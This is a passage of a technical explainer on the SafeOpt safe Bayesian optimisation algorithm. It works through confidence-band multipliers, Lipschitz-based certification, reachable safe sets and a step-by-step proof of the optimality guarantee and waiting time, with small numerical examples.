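With many inputs, θ becomes a function, and the bet on reading t uses θ(x_t). The proof allows the algorithm to choose x_t by any rule based on the earlier readings, because the next factor still averages at most 1. The function space may have infinitely many dimensions, so Whitehouse and colleagues first prove the result for finitely many basis functions and then let their number grow.

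Making the band hold in every round widens it only modestly. With R = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the noise part of the multiplier for one repeatedly measured input is 3.15 after the first reading, 3.50 after 20 and 4.01 after 1,000. The multiplier for an ordinary 99% interval, which is valid for only one look, is 2.58.

### How much narrower the band could be

The confidence band can still be tightened somewhat. Flynn and Reeb, in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024), construct a set of functions that contains the true one in every round with high probability, rather than starting from a multiple of the standard deviation. The upper bound at an input is the highest value that any function in the set takes there, and the lower bound is the lowest. These bounds remain valid when inputs are chosen using past data, as SafeOpt requires.

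For the usual form of band, Hu and Simchi-Levi showed in November 2026 that the square root of the information gain is sometimes unavoidable. They combined a linear kernel with a periodic one and constructed a rule for choosing inputs that makes the noise errors pile up at one point fixed beforehand. With probability at least 6/11, the error there is at least a constant times

B + (R/√λ) √γ_t

posterior standard deviations. This answers a question that Vakili and colleagues posed in 2021: no much smaller multiplier can work for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs. The question is still open for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, which SafeOpt users actually choose. The rule in the proof is also nothing like SafeOpt's, so a narrower band designed for SafeOpt's own choices remains possible.

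The band needs the term B for every kernel. Before the first trial, the posterior mean is zero everywhere, and a function with norm B can reach a height of B prior standard deviations at any chosen input. A band with a multiplier below B would not contain that function. A tighter analysis can shrink the noise part of the band, but a guarantee for all functions with norm up to B will always need a value for B.

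Other recent work changes the assumptions. Hu and Simchi-Levi mention guarantees by Maran and Szepesvári (2026) for a kernel that does not match the function. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, derives confidence bounds for neural networks and similar models trained on data collected during optimization. These bounds might be useful in a SafeOpt-type proof, but the paper does not give one because it studies finding the optimum without a safety threshold.

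### From a valid band to a safe search

Once the band is valid, proving safety takes only a few lines. If the good event occurs, L is a correct Lipschitz constant and every seed is safe, then S_t contains only safe inputs in every round.

The seed set S_0 is safe by assumption. Now suppose that S_{t−1} is safe, and take any input x′ in S_t. By the certification rule, some x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Therefore

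h ≤ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

The first inequality is the rule, the second uses the band, and the third uses L. So x′ is safe, and the same argument applies in the next round. Since the algorithm samples only from S_t, every trial is safe.

In the toy problem with the valid multiplier, the algorithm certifies 0.25 from the seed. The four quantities are 0.3, 0.305, 0.785 and 0.94, and the large gap between the second and third shows how much caution the wide band adds.

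SafeOpt uses the intersection of all the intervals so far. This doesn't weaken the probability guarantee because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, if the function lies in every interval, it also lies in their intersection. Errors don't accumulate along a chain of certifications, because the step from x to x′ uses only the fact that l_t(x) is at most f(x), which the good event guarantees at every input.

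The proof does not use expanders, maximisers or the accuracy ε, so an algorithm that picked inputs from S_t at random would be just as safe. Safety also doesn't depend on the information gain growing slowly. If γ_t grew in proportion to t, the multiplier would become enormous and the safe set might never expand, but every trial would still be safe. With the 812-standard-deviation band, the toy search would measure only its seed for thousands of rounds. Fiedler and colleagues note that slow growth matters for the optimality clause, which may otherwise be empty.

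If a multiplier contains γ_t, underestimating γ_t makes the confidence band too narrow. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention that one can approximate γ_t numerically to within a small constant factor, but for safety the user has to make sure that any error is an overestimate. The log-determinant formula avoids this problem.

Fiedler and colleagues use almost the same induction for their own algorithm, LoSBO, without any confidence band. If the noise never exceeds E in size, a reading y at x guarantees that f(x) is at least y − E. LoSBO certifies x′ if

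y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Safety then holds in every run, with no δ, as long as L, E and the seed set are right. The multiplier affects only where the algorithm explores, and the user can change it freely, even during the search. The bound E may also vary with the input and the round.

A drawback is that LoSBO cannot average readings when it certifies an input. Suppose the toy noise is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. To certify the input 1 from the input 0.75, where the true value is 0.57, LoSBO needs a single reading there of at least 0.715. About one reading in seven is that high. Gaussian noise has no finite bound, so the guarantee does not cover it. Fiedler and colleagues also have no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, although it performed well in their experiments.

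### Noise with heavy tails

All the multipliers above require bounded noise or noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Noise from a Student's t distribution produces extreme readings more often and does not meet this condition for any R. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead assumes that the user can simulate the noise. In each round, its algorithm draws a batch of noise samples and takes the largest absolute value as a bound e_t on that round's noise. With the paper's settings and a single function, this takes 71 samples in the first round and 128 in the twentieth. With 99.9% confidence, every e_t is large enough that the real noise in that round has at most a 10% chance of exceeding it.

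The multiplier is then

b_t = B + √(m/λ) √(e_1² + … + e_t²),

where m is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + λI)⁻¹ and lies below 1. It follows from the same split of the error as the log-determinant bound. The difference is that this formula adds up the worst cases, so positive and negative noise no longer cancel. If the algorithm measures one input repeatedly and the noise bound stays at e, the half-width of the band approaches e instead of zero. Near the threshold, this can stop the search altogether. The paper's optimality result depends on how fast the multiplier grows, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish that rate.

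The theorem presents safety as a joint guarantee over all rounds, but the proof does not support this. The 10% limit applies to the noise in each round separately, while the band in round 20 uses all 20 noise bounds. If the rounds are independent, the argument guarantees only a 12% probability (0.9²⁰) that all 20 bounds hold. The true probability that the band holds may be much higher, because the band needs only the sum of squares to stay within its limit and can therefore hold despite some exceptionally large readings. A joint guarantee would be possible if the algorithm also divided the 10% among the rounds, as it already does with the 0.1%. Round 20 would then require about 88,000 noise samples instead of 128, which would usually produce a larger e_t and a wider band.

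The experiments are limited evidence about heavy tails. In one, the noise followed a Student's t distribution with a scale of one fifth of the input, and a standard safe algorithm violated the threshold while the new one did not. But the standard algorithm used R = 0.00001, and the noise scale at an input of 1 is 0.2, 20,000 times larger. An algorithm with an R that much too small could fail with Gaussian noise too. The other main test, on a simulated robot arm, had no violations in 200 iterations, but its noise was Gaussian.

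The 2026 method by Tokmak and colleagues, which takes the band's edges from many random functions that fit the readings, also allows heavy-tailed noise. On a grid of 1,000 inputs, the simplest rule for how many functions to use required 21,338. A refined rule, based on how many functions touch the edges, required 1,877 in total.

This guarantee assumes that, given the readings, the true function follows the same distribution as the random functions. The algorithm draws each random function's coefficients, then adjusts them as little as possible to make the function fit the readings. In general, the resulting distribution is not the one Bayes' rule would give, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that treating the true function as a draw from it is a modelling assumption. A user who doubts that assumption cannot rely on the guarantee's δ.

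For a planned run of 20 trials, a user could turn the per-iteration guarantee into a joint one by lowering the allowed risk from 10% to 0.5% per trial. With the additional 0.1% risk per trial of an unrepresentative sample, the risk for the whole run would be at most 12%. Under the simplest rule, lowering the allowed risk this far would require roughly twenty times as many random functions in each round.

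## The reachable safe set and the epsilon-optimum

The optimality clause compares the recommended input with the benchmark f*_ε, not with the global optimum, the highest value of f anywhere. In the original SafeOpt, where safety depends only on the score, the global optimum is safe whenever any input is, but there may be no chain of certified inputs leading to it. Sui and colleagues met such cases in their simulations. They measured how far the best value tried so far fell short of the best value SafeOpt could reach with perfect knowledge. For an ordinary optimiser without a safety rule, the average shortfall became negative, because the optimiser had found safe inputs that were better than any SafeOpt could reach.

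### The reachability operator

Suppose someone knows f to within ε at every input in a set S. The one-step reachability operator adds to S every input that this knowledge is sure to certify:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x ∈ D : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

This is SafeOpt's certification rule with f(x′) − ε in place of the lower bound l_t(x′). If the interval at x′ contains f(x′) and is no wider than ε, the lower bound is at least f(x′) − ε.

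Applying the operator again adds the inputs that the new members can certify, and so on. Each application either adds at least one input or changes nothing, so on a finite input set the growth must end. The final set, written R̄_ε(S_0), is the reachable safe set, and the benchmark is the highest value in it:

f*_ε = max f(x) over all x in R̄_ε(S_0).

The definition uses the true function, so the user cannot compute the set or the benchmark before the search.

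Berkenkamp and colleagues describe ε as a minimum slack on the safety constraints. Subtracting ε from every value has the same effect as raising the threshold by ε. If L is correct, every reachable input outside the seed set therefore has a true value of at least h + ε. In the toy problem, ε = 0.1 excludes the safe inputs −1 and 1, just as a threshold of 0.4 would. The benchmark doesn't change, because the highest value is at the seed.

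### An example with five inputs

Take five inputs one unit apart, with values 1.0, 0.7, 0.55, 1.0 and 1.5. The threshold is 0, the seed is the first input, and L = 0.5, the smallest correct value.

With ε = 0.04, the first input certifies the second, because 1.0 − 0.04 − 0.5 = 0.46 is above the threshold. The second certifies the third by a margin of 0.16, the third certifies the fourth by only 0.01, and the fourth certifies the fifth easily. Every input is reachable, so the benchmark is 1.5 and the theorem guarantees a recommendation with a value of at least 1.46.

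With ε = 0.1, the step from the third input to the fourth fails, because 0.55 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.05. The first and second inputs are too far away to certify the fourth. The reachable set therefore ends at the third input, the benchmark is 1.0, and the guarantee is a value of at least 0.9. The seed already has value 1.0, so an algorithm that always recommended the seed would meet this guarantee.

The table adds some variations on the same function.

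| Seed | L | ε | Reachable inputs | Benchmark f*_ε | Promised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.04 | All five | 1.5 | 1.46 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | First to third | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First | 0.6 | 0.04 | First to third | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | Third only | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 0.1 | Third to fifth | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The accuracy ε therefore both sets the shortfall that the theorem permits and limits which inputs count as reachable. Raising ε from 0.04 to 0.1 lowers the promise by 0.56, of which 0.06 comes from the larger shortfall and 0.5 from losing the last two inputs. The second loss is sudden, since the promise is 1.45 at ε = 0.05 but below 0.95 for any larger ε. A user can't predict where such a drop will occur, because that depends on the unknown function.

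To separate the global optimum from the two reachable optima, suppose the function continues to the right of the fifth input, drops below zero, and later rises to a safe peak of 2.0. For a search with ε = 0.1 from the first input, there are now three different values:

- The global optimum is 2.0.
- The best value reachable with perfect knowledge, f*_0, is 1.5.
- The best value reachable with error ε, f*_ε, is 1.0.

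More measurements can get SafeOpt from 1.0 to 1.5 by reducing the error at the third input, but no number of them will get it to 2.0.

### The seed, unsafe gaps and the grid

The second row of the table and the last two differ only in the seed, yet the promised value ranges from 0.45 to 1.4. Reachability is also asymmetric. The search can get from the first input to the third, but with ε = 0.1 it cannot get back, because the third input's value is too low to certify any neighbour.

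Adding a safe seed cannot lower the benchmark, and a seed on the far side of an unsafe gap makes the region there reachable. Stenger and colleagues mention optimising the controller in simulation first to find a good seed, but warn against tuning it too closely to a simulator that differs from the real machine.

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. From a safe input x′, it can certify only inputs within a distance of (f(x′) − h)/L, and if L is correct, everything within that distance is safe. With one parameter, it therefore cannot get past an unsafe input. With two or more, it may find a way around, unless the unsafe region completely separates the seed from the better inputs. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions occur even when tuning linear control systems, and that SafeOpt's result depends strongly on where it starts. Their algorithm crosses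 gaps by interrupting risky trials and switching to a backup controller.

Some inputs can be unreachable even when every input is safe. All five inputs in the example are safe, but with ε = 0.1 the search stops at the third, partly because the grid is coarse. A step to the nearest neighbour requires a safety margin of L times the grid spacing, here 0.5, plus ε, and the third input's margin is only 0.55. If the user adds the four midpoints, with values halfway between those of their neighbours, the 0.5 falls to 0.25. Every input is then reachable from the first, still with ε = 0.1, and the guaranteed value rises from 0.9 to 1.4.

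On a fine enough grid, reachability depends only on whether some continuous route from the seed stays strictly above h + ε. L then affects how many steps the route takes, but not whether it exists. The finer grid has nine inputs instead of five, which lengthens the waiting time t* because its formula includes the size of the reachable set.

### When L is wrong

The third row of the table uses an overstated L of 0.6. The third input, with a value of 0.55, then cannot certify the fourth even at ε = 0, so better measurements don't help. The search is still safe, and the theorem still applies because 0.6 is a valid upper limit on the slope. But the theorem now guarantees a recommendation with a value close to 1.0 at best, and the user cannot learn from the run that an input with a value of 1.5 was two steps away.

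If L is set too low, the algorithm can certify unsafe inputs even when the confidence band is correct. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the true values at four inputs spaced one unit apart are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the user sets L to 0.3. Even if the algorithm knows the first value exactly, it certifies the fourth input because 1.0 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, although that input's true value is 0.5 below the threshold.

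It is therefore better to overestimate L, but estimates from examples may be too low. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the slopes of several random functions drawn from the model. The next function drawn could be steeper than all of them.

Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm for heavy-tailed noise replaces L with the function's norm and the distance defined by the kernel, in both the certification rule and the reachability operator. This has to allow for the steepest function with that norm, which for the toy kernel and a norm of 1 means a slope of about 1.41 over short distances. With L = 0.86 and perfect knowledge, the search could reach all the safe inputs, from −1 to 1, but with the kernel distance it would stop at −0.75 and 0.75.

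### Could another algorithm certify more?

SafeOpt can certify inputs outside R̄_ε(S_0). Sui and colleagues are therefore wrong to justify their benchmark by saying it is easy to see that no algorithm "able to learn f only up to ε" could ever do so.

The operator uses a lower bound a full ε below the true value, but the lower end of an interval of width ε may be higher. In the five-input example with ε = 0.1, suppose the interval at the third input runs from 0.52 to 0.62. It contains the true value of 0.55, and its lower end is high enough to certify the fourth input, which lies outside R̄_0.1(S_0). The algorithm may therefore certify inputs beyond R̄_ε(S_0), the set it is sure to certify eventually. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that it can certify at most R̄_0(S_0) while the band is correct.

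For this larger set, a version of the claim does hold. Suppose an algorithm knows f exactly on R̄_0(S_0), and otherwise knows only that L is a valid Lipschitz constant. For any input x outside the set, consider the function

g(x) = max of f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) over all x′ in R̄_0(S_0).

The function g agrees with f on the whole reachable set and satisfies the Lipschitz bound L, but it is below the safety threshold h at every input outside that set. If L is 0.6 in the example, g takes the values 1.0, 0.7, 0.55 and −0.05 at the first four inputs. The algorithm cannot rule out g from what it knows, so it has no grounds to certify the fourth input as safe.

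An algorithm that uses more information than the Lipschitz constant can expand beyond SafeOpt's reachable safe set. Suppose the kernel is periodic, so that every function in its space repeats after a fixed distance. Once the algorithm has measured the seed well enough to put the seed's lower bound above h, the input one period away has the same lower bound and must also be safe, even if an unsafe valley lies between the two. SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule does not use this information, although the model behind the confidence band contains it.

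Sui and colleagues propose a variant that also certifies an input when its own lower confidence bound is at least h. In their proof for this variant, they replace |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 with |D|, the total number of inputs, in the condition for t*, because R̄_0(S_0) no longer limits how far the safe set can grow.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines reachability without L. It considers every Gaussian process model, fitted to any data, whose band contains the true safety function and extends at most ε either side of the mean throughout S. Its operator adds the inputs that all these models would certify as safe. For the same function and seed, the resulting reachable optimum can differ from that of Sui and colleagues, so a guarantee of coming within ε of one gives little assurance about the other.

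*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) also builds its reachable set from confidence bounds, and describes it as the largest set that any safe learning algorithm can explore. Sui and colleagues make much the same claim for a set built from L. Both claims need a condition about what information the algorithm has, like the one in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), which describes its own reachable set as the most that any safe algorithm "with the same knowledge" could reach.

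Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. *Transductive Active Learning* experimentally compares its new methods with a version of SafeOpt that was given the true Lipschitz constants. The new methods generally did as well or better, and the paper attributes this partly to less cautious expansion. But they also choose their trials differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of L.

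### When to stop, and what to use afterwards

The user can stop the search once

w_t(x) ≤ ε for every expander and every maximiser x.

Assume that the band is correct. The best certified input x* is always a maximiser, because its upper bound is at least its true value, which no other certified input's lower bound can exceed. Its interval is at most ε wide, so its lower bound is at least f(x*) − ε. The recommended input x̂ has the highest lower bound of all, hence

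f(x̂) ≥ l_t(x̂) ≥ l_t(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε.

If the expanders' widths are all at most ε and the certification rule has nothing left to add, the safe set already contains the whole reachable set R̄_ε(S_0). Then f(x*) is at least f*_ε, which gives the promised lower bound of f*_ε − ε. The same inequalities also put the lower bound l_t(x̂) within ε of the benchmark, so the user has a guaranteed value for the recommendation. A user who cares more about reach than precision could require a smaller width for expanders than for maximisers, and the same argument would work with two different accuracies.

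The algorithm should stop only when the certification rule has no more inputs to add, a condition that is easy to miss. The rule takes only one step per round, and a newly certified input may already have a narrow interval because of nearby measurements. The rule could then use that input to certify another in the next round without a new trial, so stopping now would miss it. The 2015 pseudocode avoids this by leaving the interval at a new input infinitely wide until the following round. SafeOpt-MC computes intervals everywhere, so an implementation should repeat the certification step until the safe set stops growing, and only then check the interval widths.

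In the toy problem with the valid log-determinant multiplier, narrowing the interval at a single input to a width of 0.1 takes about 110 readings of that input, and narrowing it to 0.04 takes about 760. Readings at neighbouring inputs can lower these numbers. The waiting time t* is a worst-case limit, so the stopping condition may hold much earlier.

The optimality guarantee applies only to the recommended input. The inputs tried during the search must be safe, but they can be poor, and often they have to be. In the five-input example, the search can reach the fourth input only once the lower bound at the third, whose true value is 0.55, is at least 0.5. It therefore has to measure the third input repeatedly, although it is the worst of the five. If the search continues after t*, it may keep trying poor inputs near the threshold even though its recommendation is already good. For a patient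 receiving spinal stimulation, the theorem guarantees that every session is at least tolerable and that the setting recommended at the end is close to the benchmark. It does not guarantee a good average over the sessions before that.

The algorithm may even recommend an input it has never tried, if measurements around that input have raised its lower bound above all others. The regret that Sui and colleagues plot for their simulations is different because it uses the true value of the best input tried so far. On a real machine, noise would keep the user from knowing for certain which input that was.

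## Why exploration must finish: the proof step by step

Once the band is valid, safety follows in a few lines. The optimality clause needs a longer argument, because the algorithm could in principle keep measuring forever without certifying the inputs that matter. Sui and colleagues only sketched this argument in 2015 and left the details to a longer version of their paper. Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote out the full chain of lemmas for several constraints. The StageOpt paper, also by Sui and colleagues, gives most of the same chain in its appendix for one function f and one threshold h, and the steps below use that simpler case.

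Every reading at an uncertain input reveals information, but the total information available grows slowly with the number of readings, so the confidence intervals at the sampled inputs must become narrow. Once they are narrow, either the safe set grows or the algorithm has certified everything the theorem requires. The safe set can grow only a limited number of times because it is finite.

### Step 1: intervals only narrow, and the safe set only grows

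Because SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise, so the width w_t(x) never increases.

The safe set therefore never loses an input. A seed's lower bound starts at h and its distance to itself is zero, so the seed always passes the certification test. If x certifies x′ in one round, it does so again in the next, because the lower bound at x never decreases.

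This step uses only the intersection. It needs no assumption about the function or the noise.

### Step 2: while the safe set stands still, candidates can only drop out

Suppose the safe set is the same in rounds t and t + 1. An expander is a safe input whose upper bound is high enough to certify some input outside the safe set. Upper bounds never rise and the inputs outside are the same, so no new expander can appear. A maximiser is a safe input whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. That lower bound never falls, so no new maximiser can appear either.

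When the safe set grows, both sets of candidates may grow too, as Sui and colleagues note in the 2015 paper, but only newly certified inputs can join them. An older input that has dropped out of either set never returns to it, because its upper bound never rises, the best lower bound never falls, and fewer inputs remain outside the safe set. In the toy problem, once the lower bound at 0 exceeds the upper bound at 0.5, the input 0.5 can never again be a candidate for the optimum.

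Like the previous step, this one relies only on the intersected intervals. It also uses the definitions of expanders and maximisers.

### Step 3: the widest interval must shrink

The algorithm always measures the expander or maximiser with the widest interval. The proof bounds that width by summing the variances at all the inputs tried so far and comparing the total with the information gained from the readings.

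Before the reading in round t, the model's variance for y_t is σ_{t−1}²(x_t) + σ², where σ² is the part due to noise. The information in a Gaussian reading is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the noise variance. Srinivas and colleagues use this to write the information from t readings as a sum, which by definition is at most γ_t:

½ Σ log(1 + σ_{j−1}²(x_j)/σ²) ≤ γ_t, summing over j = 1, …, t.

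The next task is to turn logarithms of variances into variances. If v is a variance between 0 and 1, then

v ≤ log(1 + v/σ²) / log(1 + 1/σ²).

The two sides are equal at v = 0 and at v = 1. The right-hand side is a concave curve, so between those points it lies above the straight line v. Applying this to every reading gives

Σ σ_{j−1}²(x_j) ≤ 2γ_t / log(1 + σ⁻²).

In the toy problem, the first two readings are at 0 and 0.5. The variances just before each reading are 1 and 0.40, which sum to 1.40. The readings carry 2.31 and 1.86 units of information, so the bound on this sum is 2 × 4.16/4.62 = 1.80.

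An interval is at most 2b_t posterior standard deviations wide, and the proof takes b_t to be non-decreasing. Squaring the widths and adding them up therefore gives

Σ w_j(x_j)² ≤ 4b_t² Σ σ_{j−1}²(x_j) ≤ C_1 b_t² γ_t, with C_1 = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²).

The 8 is the product of a 4 from squaring the width and a 2 from the one-half in the information formula. Berkenkamp and colleagues write b_t instead of b_t² in these inequalities, but their final bound has the square.

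Now let t_0 be the round of the last expansion, and take any round j since then. By step 2, the input x_t was already a candidate in round j. The algorithm chose x_j instead, so the interval at x_j was at least as wide as the one at x_t, which has not widened since. Each squared width since the expansion is therefore at least w_t(x_t)². There are t − t_0 of them after round t_0, so

w_t(x_t) ≤ √(C_1 b_t² γ_t / (t − t_0)).

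Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds without an expansion, or somewhat more if b_t and γ_t grow.

This step assumes that b_t never decreases, that the algorithm samples the widest interval, and that the prior variance k(x, x) is at most 1. Srinivas and colleagues state the last restriction, but the SafeOpt theorems do not repeat it. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, C_1 is 1.73. If the prior variance were 100, the same derivation would give a constant of 87, so using 1.73 would give a waiting time far too short. Dividing all function values, along with h, ε and σ, by the prior standard deviation avoids the problem.

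The constant is also larger than necessary, because the straight-line comparison is exact for an input with variance 1 but loose for one the algorithm has already measured well. With σ = 0.1, it overstates very small variances by a factor of nearly 22.

The first three steps don't involve the true function or probability, so the intervals narrow on schedule in every run, even when the band is wrong. Narrow intervals are therefore not evidence that the band is valid. If the user sets the norm bound B too low, the band is narrower from the start and the search meets its stopping condition sooner.

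### Step 4: narrow intervals force an expansion

This step uses the true function. If every expander's interval has width at most ε but some input in the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S_0) is still uncertified, then on the good event the algorithm must certify a new input no later than the next round.

The proof first shows that some uncertified input is only one step away. If one application of the reachability operator added nothing to S_t, further applications would add nothing either. Since S_t contains the seeds, it would then contain everything reachable from them, contrary to the assumption. So there is an uncertified input x and a certified input z with

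f(z) − ε − L · d(z, x) ≥ h.

The upper bound at z is at least f(z), so z could certify x if its value were as high as its upper bound. This makes z an expander, and its interval is at most ε wide. Therefore

l_t(z) ≥ u_t(z) − ε ≥ f(z) − ε ≥ h + L · d(z, x).

This is exactly the condition under which SafeOpt certifies x.

The step requires the upper half of the band to hold, which means no upper bound is below the true value. It also requires the algorithm to certify inputs with the Lipschitz rule, because that same formula defines the reachable set.

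### Step 5: the number of expansions is limited

On the good event, the safe set never leaves R̄_0(S_0), the set that the algorithm could certify with perfect knowledge. The seeds belong to that set by definition. Suppose that all the inputs certified so far belong to it, and that one of them, x, now certifies x′. Then

h ≤ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′),

so someone who knew f(x) exactly could certify x′ as well. Hence x′ also belongs to R̄_0(S_0).

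Each expansion adds at least one input to the safe set, so there can be at most |R̄_0(S_0)| − |S_0| expansions. This step uses the lower half of the band and, like step 4, the Lipschitz rule. With a different certification rule, the safe set could grow beyond R̄_0(S_0), and this bound would no longer hold.

### Steps 4 and 5 with two inputs

Suppose two inputs, A and B, are one unit apart. The threshold is 0, L is 0.5, and A is the seed. To certify B, the algorithm needs a lower bound of at least 0.5 at A. For ε = 0.1, the table shows the margin by which A certifies B, first when the value at A is known with error ε and then when it is known exactly.

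| True value at A | Margin with error ε | Margin with perfect knowledge | Consequence on the good event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | B is certified by the time the interval at A is 0.1 wide |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.05 | B may be certified at that width, or only later |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 | B is never certified |

Step 4 applies in the top row. An interval of width 0.1 that contains 0.70 has a lower bound of at least 0.60, which is above 0.5. A remains an expander until the algorithm certifies B, because A's upper bound is at least 0.70.

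The algorithm will usually certify B much earlier than the proof guarantees. Suppose the value at B is 0.9, and take the noise, kernel and valid log-determinant multiplier from the toy problem. The function's norm is then 0.98, within the bound of 1. Seven readings of A that average 0.70 raise A's lower bound to 0.51, which is enough to certify B. The proof requires about 110 readings, which narrow the interval to 0.1, because it uses the same ε for every input, however large the margin at that input.

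Step 5 applies in the bottom row. The lower bound at A can never exceed 0.40 while the band is correct, so no number of readings will certify B. The Lipschitz constant allows the value at B to be 0.3, which is safe, but also −0.1, which is unsafe.

In the middle row, neither step determines what happens at a width of 0.1. But if the algorithm keeps measuring A, the interval eventually becomes narrower than 0.05. Step 4 holds for any ε, so applying it with ε = 0.05 guarantees that the algorithm has by then certified B or will do so in the next round.

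### Step 6: narrow intervals give a good recommendation

Suppose the safe set contains all of R̄_ε(S_0), and no expander or maximiser has an interval wider than ε. Then the recommended input's value is within ε of the best certified input's value, by the argument behind the stopping rule. The best certified input's value is at least the benchmark f*_ε.

The theorem also guarantees that every later recommendation has a true value of at least f*_ε − ε. The highest lower bound in the safe set never falls, so once it reaches f*_ε − ε, it stays at least that high, and on the good event the recommended input's true value is no lower than this bound. The guarantee still holds if later expansions reveal inputs much better than the benchmark f*_ε, though the recommendation may be more than ε below those inputs for a while.

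This step uses both halves of the band. It does not use L.

### Putting the waiting time together

By step 3, if the safe set has stood still for T rounds, all the relevant widths are at most ε as soon as

T ≥ C_1 b_t² γ_t / ε².

Both b_t and γ_t grow with t, so the proof uses their values in the final round, t*, to get one window length that is long enough throughout. If the safe set does not change for a whole window, step 4 implies that the algorithm has certified all of R̄_ε(S_0), and step 6 implies that its recommendation is good enough.

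Step 5 limits how many windows can contain an expansion. After at most |R̄_0(S_0)| windows, a standstill must have begun, and one more window gives the intervals time to narrow. That is where the "+ 1" in the theorem comes from. The total is |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 windows:

t* ≥ (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) · C_1 b_{t*}² γ_{t*} / ε².

Dividing both sides by b_{t*}² γ_{t*} gives the inequality in the theorem.

Since t* appears on both sides, the inequality has a solution only if t eventually outgrows b_t² γ_t by a large enough factor. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute this to the sublinear growth of γ_t, meaning that it grows more slowly than t. That alone isn't enough. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, b_t² grows about as fast as γ_t, so the product grows like γ_t². If γ_t grew like t^0.6, the product would grow like t^1.2 and overtake t. On a finite input set this cannot continue indefinitely, because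 γ_t is at most

|D| log(1 + σ⁻² t |D| max k(x, x)),

a bound that Sui and colleagues give in the 2015 paper. It grows only logarithmically in t, so a finite t* always exists. It may still be very large, since the number of inputs |D| multiplies the logarithm.

### The same steps give a smaller bound

The factor |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 is an artefact of the counting in the proof. In step 3, C_1 b_t² γ_t bounds the sum of the squared widths over rounds 1 to t. But the proof applies this full bound to each window separately, as if the information gained in earlier windows had been lost.

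A more economical count sorts the rounds by width. Call a round wide if the sampled interval is wider than ε, and narrow otherwise. Each wide round contributes more than ε² to the sum of squared widths, so by round t there can be at most C_1 b_t² γ_t / ε² wide rounds in the entire run. In a narrow round, every expander and maximiser has a width of at most ε. By step 4, the safe set must then grow in the next round unless it already contains R̄_ε(S_0). By step 5, it can grow fewer than |R̄_0(S_0)| times. So if

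t ≥ C_1 b_t² γ_t / ε² + |R̄_0(S_0)|,

at least one narrow round has passed without an expansion after it. Step 6 then guarantees the recommendation from that round on.

This count adds the size of the reachable set to the main term, whereas the theorem multiplies the main term by that size plus one. In the toy problem, the algorithm could certify nine inputs with perfect knowledge, so this count adds nine rounds, while the theorem multiplies the main term by ten. The difference is much greater on a grid with thousands of reachable inputs. It affects only the guaranteed waiting time, not how the algorithm behaves.

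The additive count also helps with Sui and colleagues' variant that certifies some inputs by their own lower bounds, where |D| replaces |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1. The extra expansions then add at most |D| rounds in total.

### Which assumption carries which clause

The table shows what each clause needs in this proof.

| Condition | Safety | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| No lower bound is above the true value | Needed | Needed in steps 5 and 6 |
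| No upper bound is below the true value | Not needed | Needed in steps 4 and 6 |
| Every seed is safe | Needed | Needed, because the intervals at the seeds start at h |
| The algorithm certifies inputs by the Lipschitz rule | Needed | Needed in steps 4 and 5 |
| The function really has Lipschitz constant L | Needed | Not needed |
| Intervals are intersected across rounds | Not needed | Needed in steps 1 to 3 |
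| The algorithm samples the widest candidate interval | Not needed | Needed in step 3 |
| Prior variance is at most 1 and b_t never falls | Not needed | Needed for the constant in step 3 |
| b_t² γ_t grows slowly enough | Not needed | Needed for t* to exist |

If an upper bound is too low, the algorithm may drop an expander that could have led to a better region, or discard the true optimum. It then makes a poor recommendation, but every trial is still safe.

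The row on the true Lipschitz constant is the least obvious. Steps 4 and 5 use L only as a number in two matching formulas, one for the certification rule and one for the reachable set, so they hold even if the function is steeper than L allows. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the function's actual Lipschitz continuity in only one lemma, the one that proves safety. If a user sets L too low, the algorithm may try unsafe inputs, but it still explores everything that the wrong L makes reachable, and its recommendation is still within ε of the best value there.

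The recommendation is safe even then, provided the band is correct and the seeds are safe. It has the highest lower bound of all certified inputs, and these include the seeds, whose lower bounds are at least h, so its own lower bound is also at least h. This argument works only when safety and performance are the same function. In SafeOpt-MC, the recommended input has the highest lower bound on performance, which does not show that it meets a separate safety limit, such as one on a drone's angular velocity.

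## How many evaluations the bound asks for

The inequality for t* contains the squared multiplier b_t² and the maximum information gain γ_t, which both grow during the search. How fast they grow determines how long the guaranteed waiting time is and whether it stays finite as the grid gets finer.

### Measuring information

After t readings, the information they carry about the function is

½ log det(I + σ⁻² K_t),

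where K_t again holds the kernel values between the tried inputs. Under the Gaussian process model, this is the mutual information between the function's values at those inputs and the noisy readings. The maximum information gain γ_t is the largest value that any list of t inputs can produce, repeats included.

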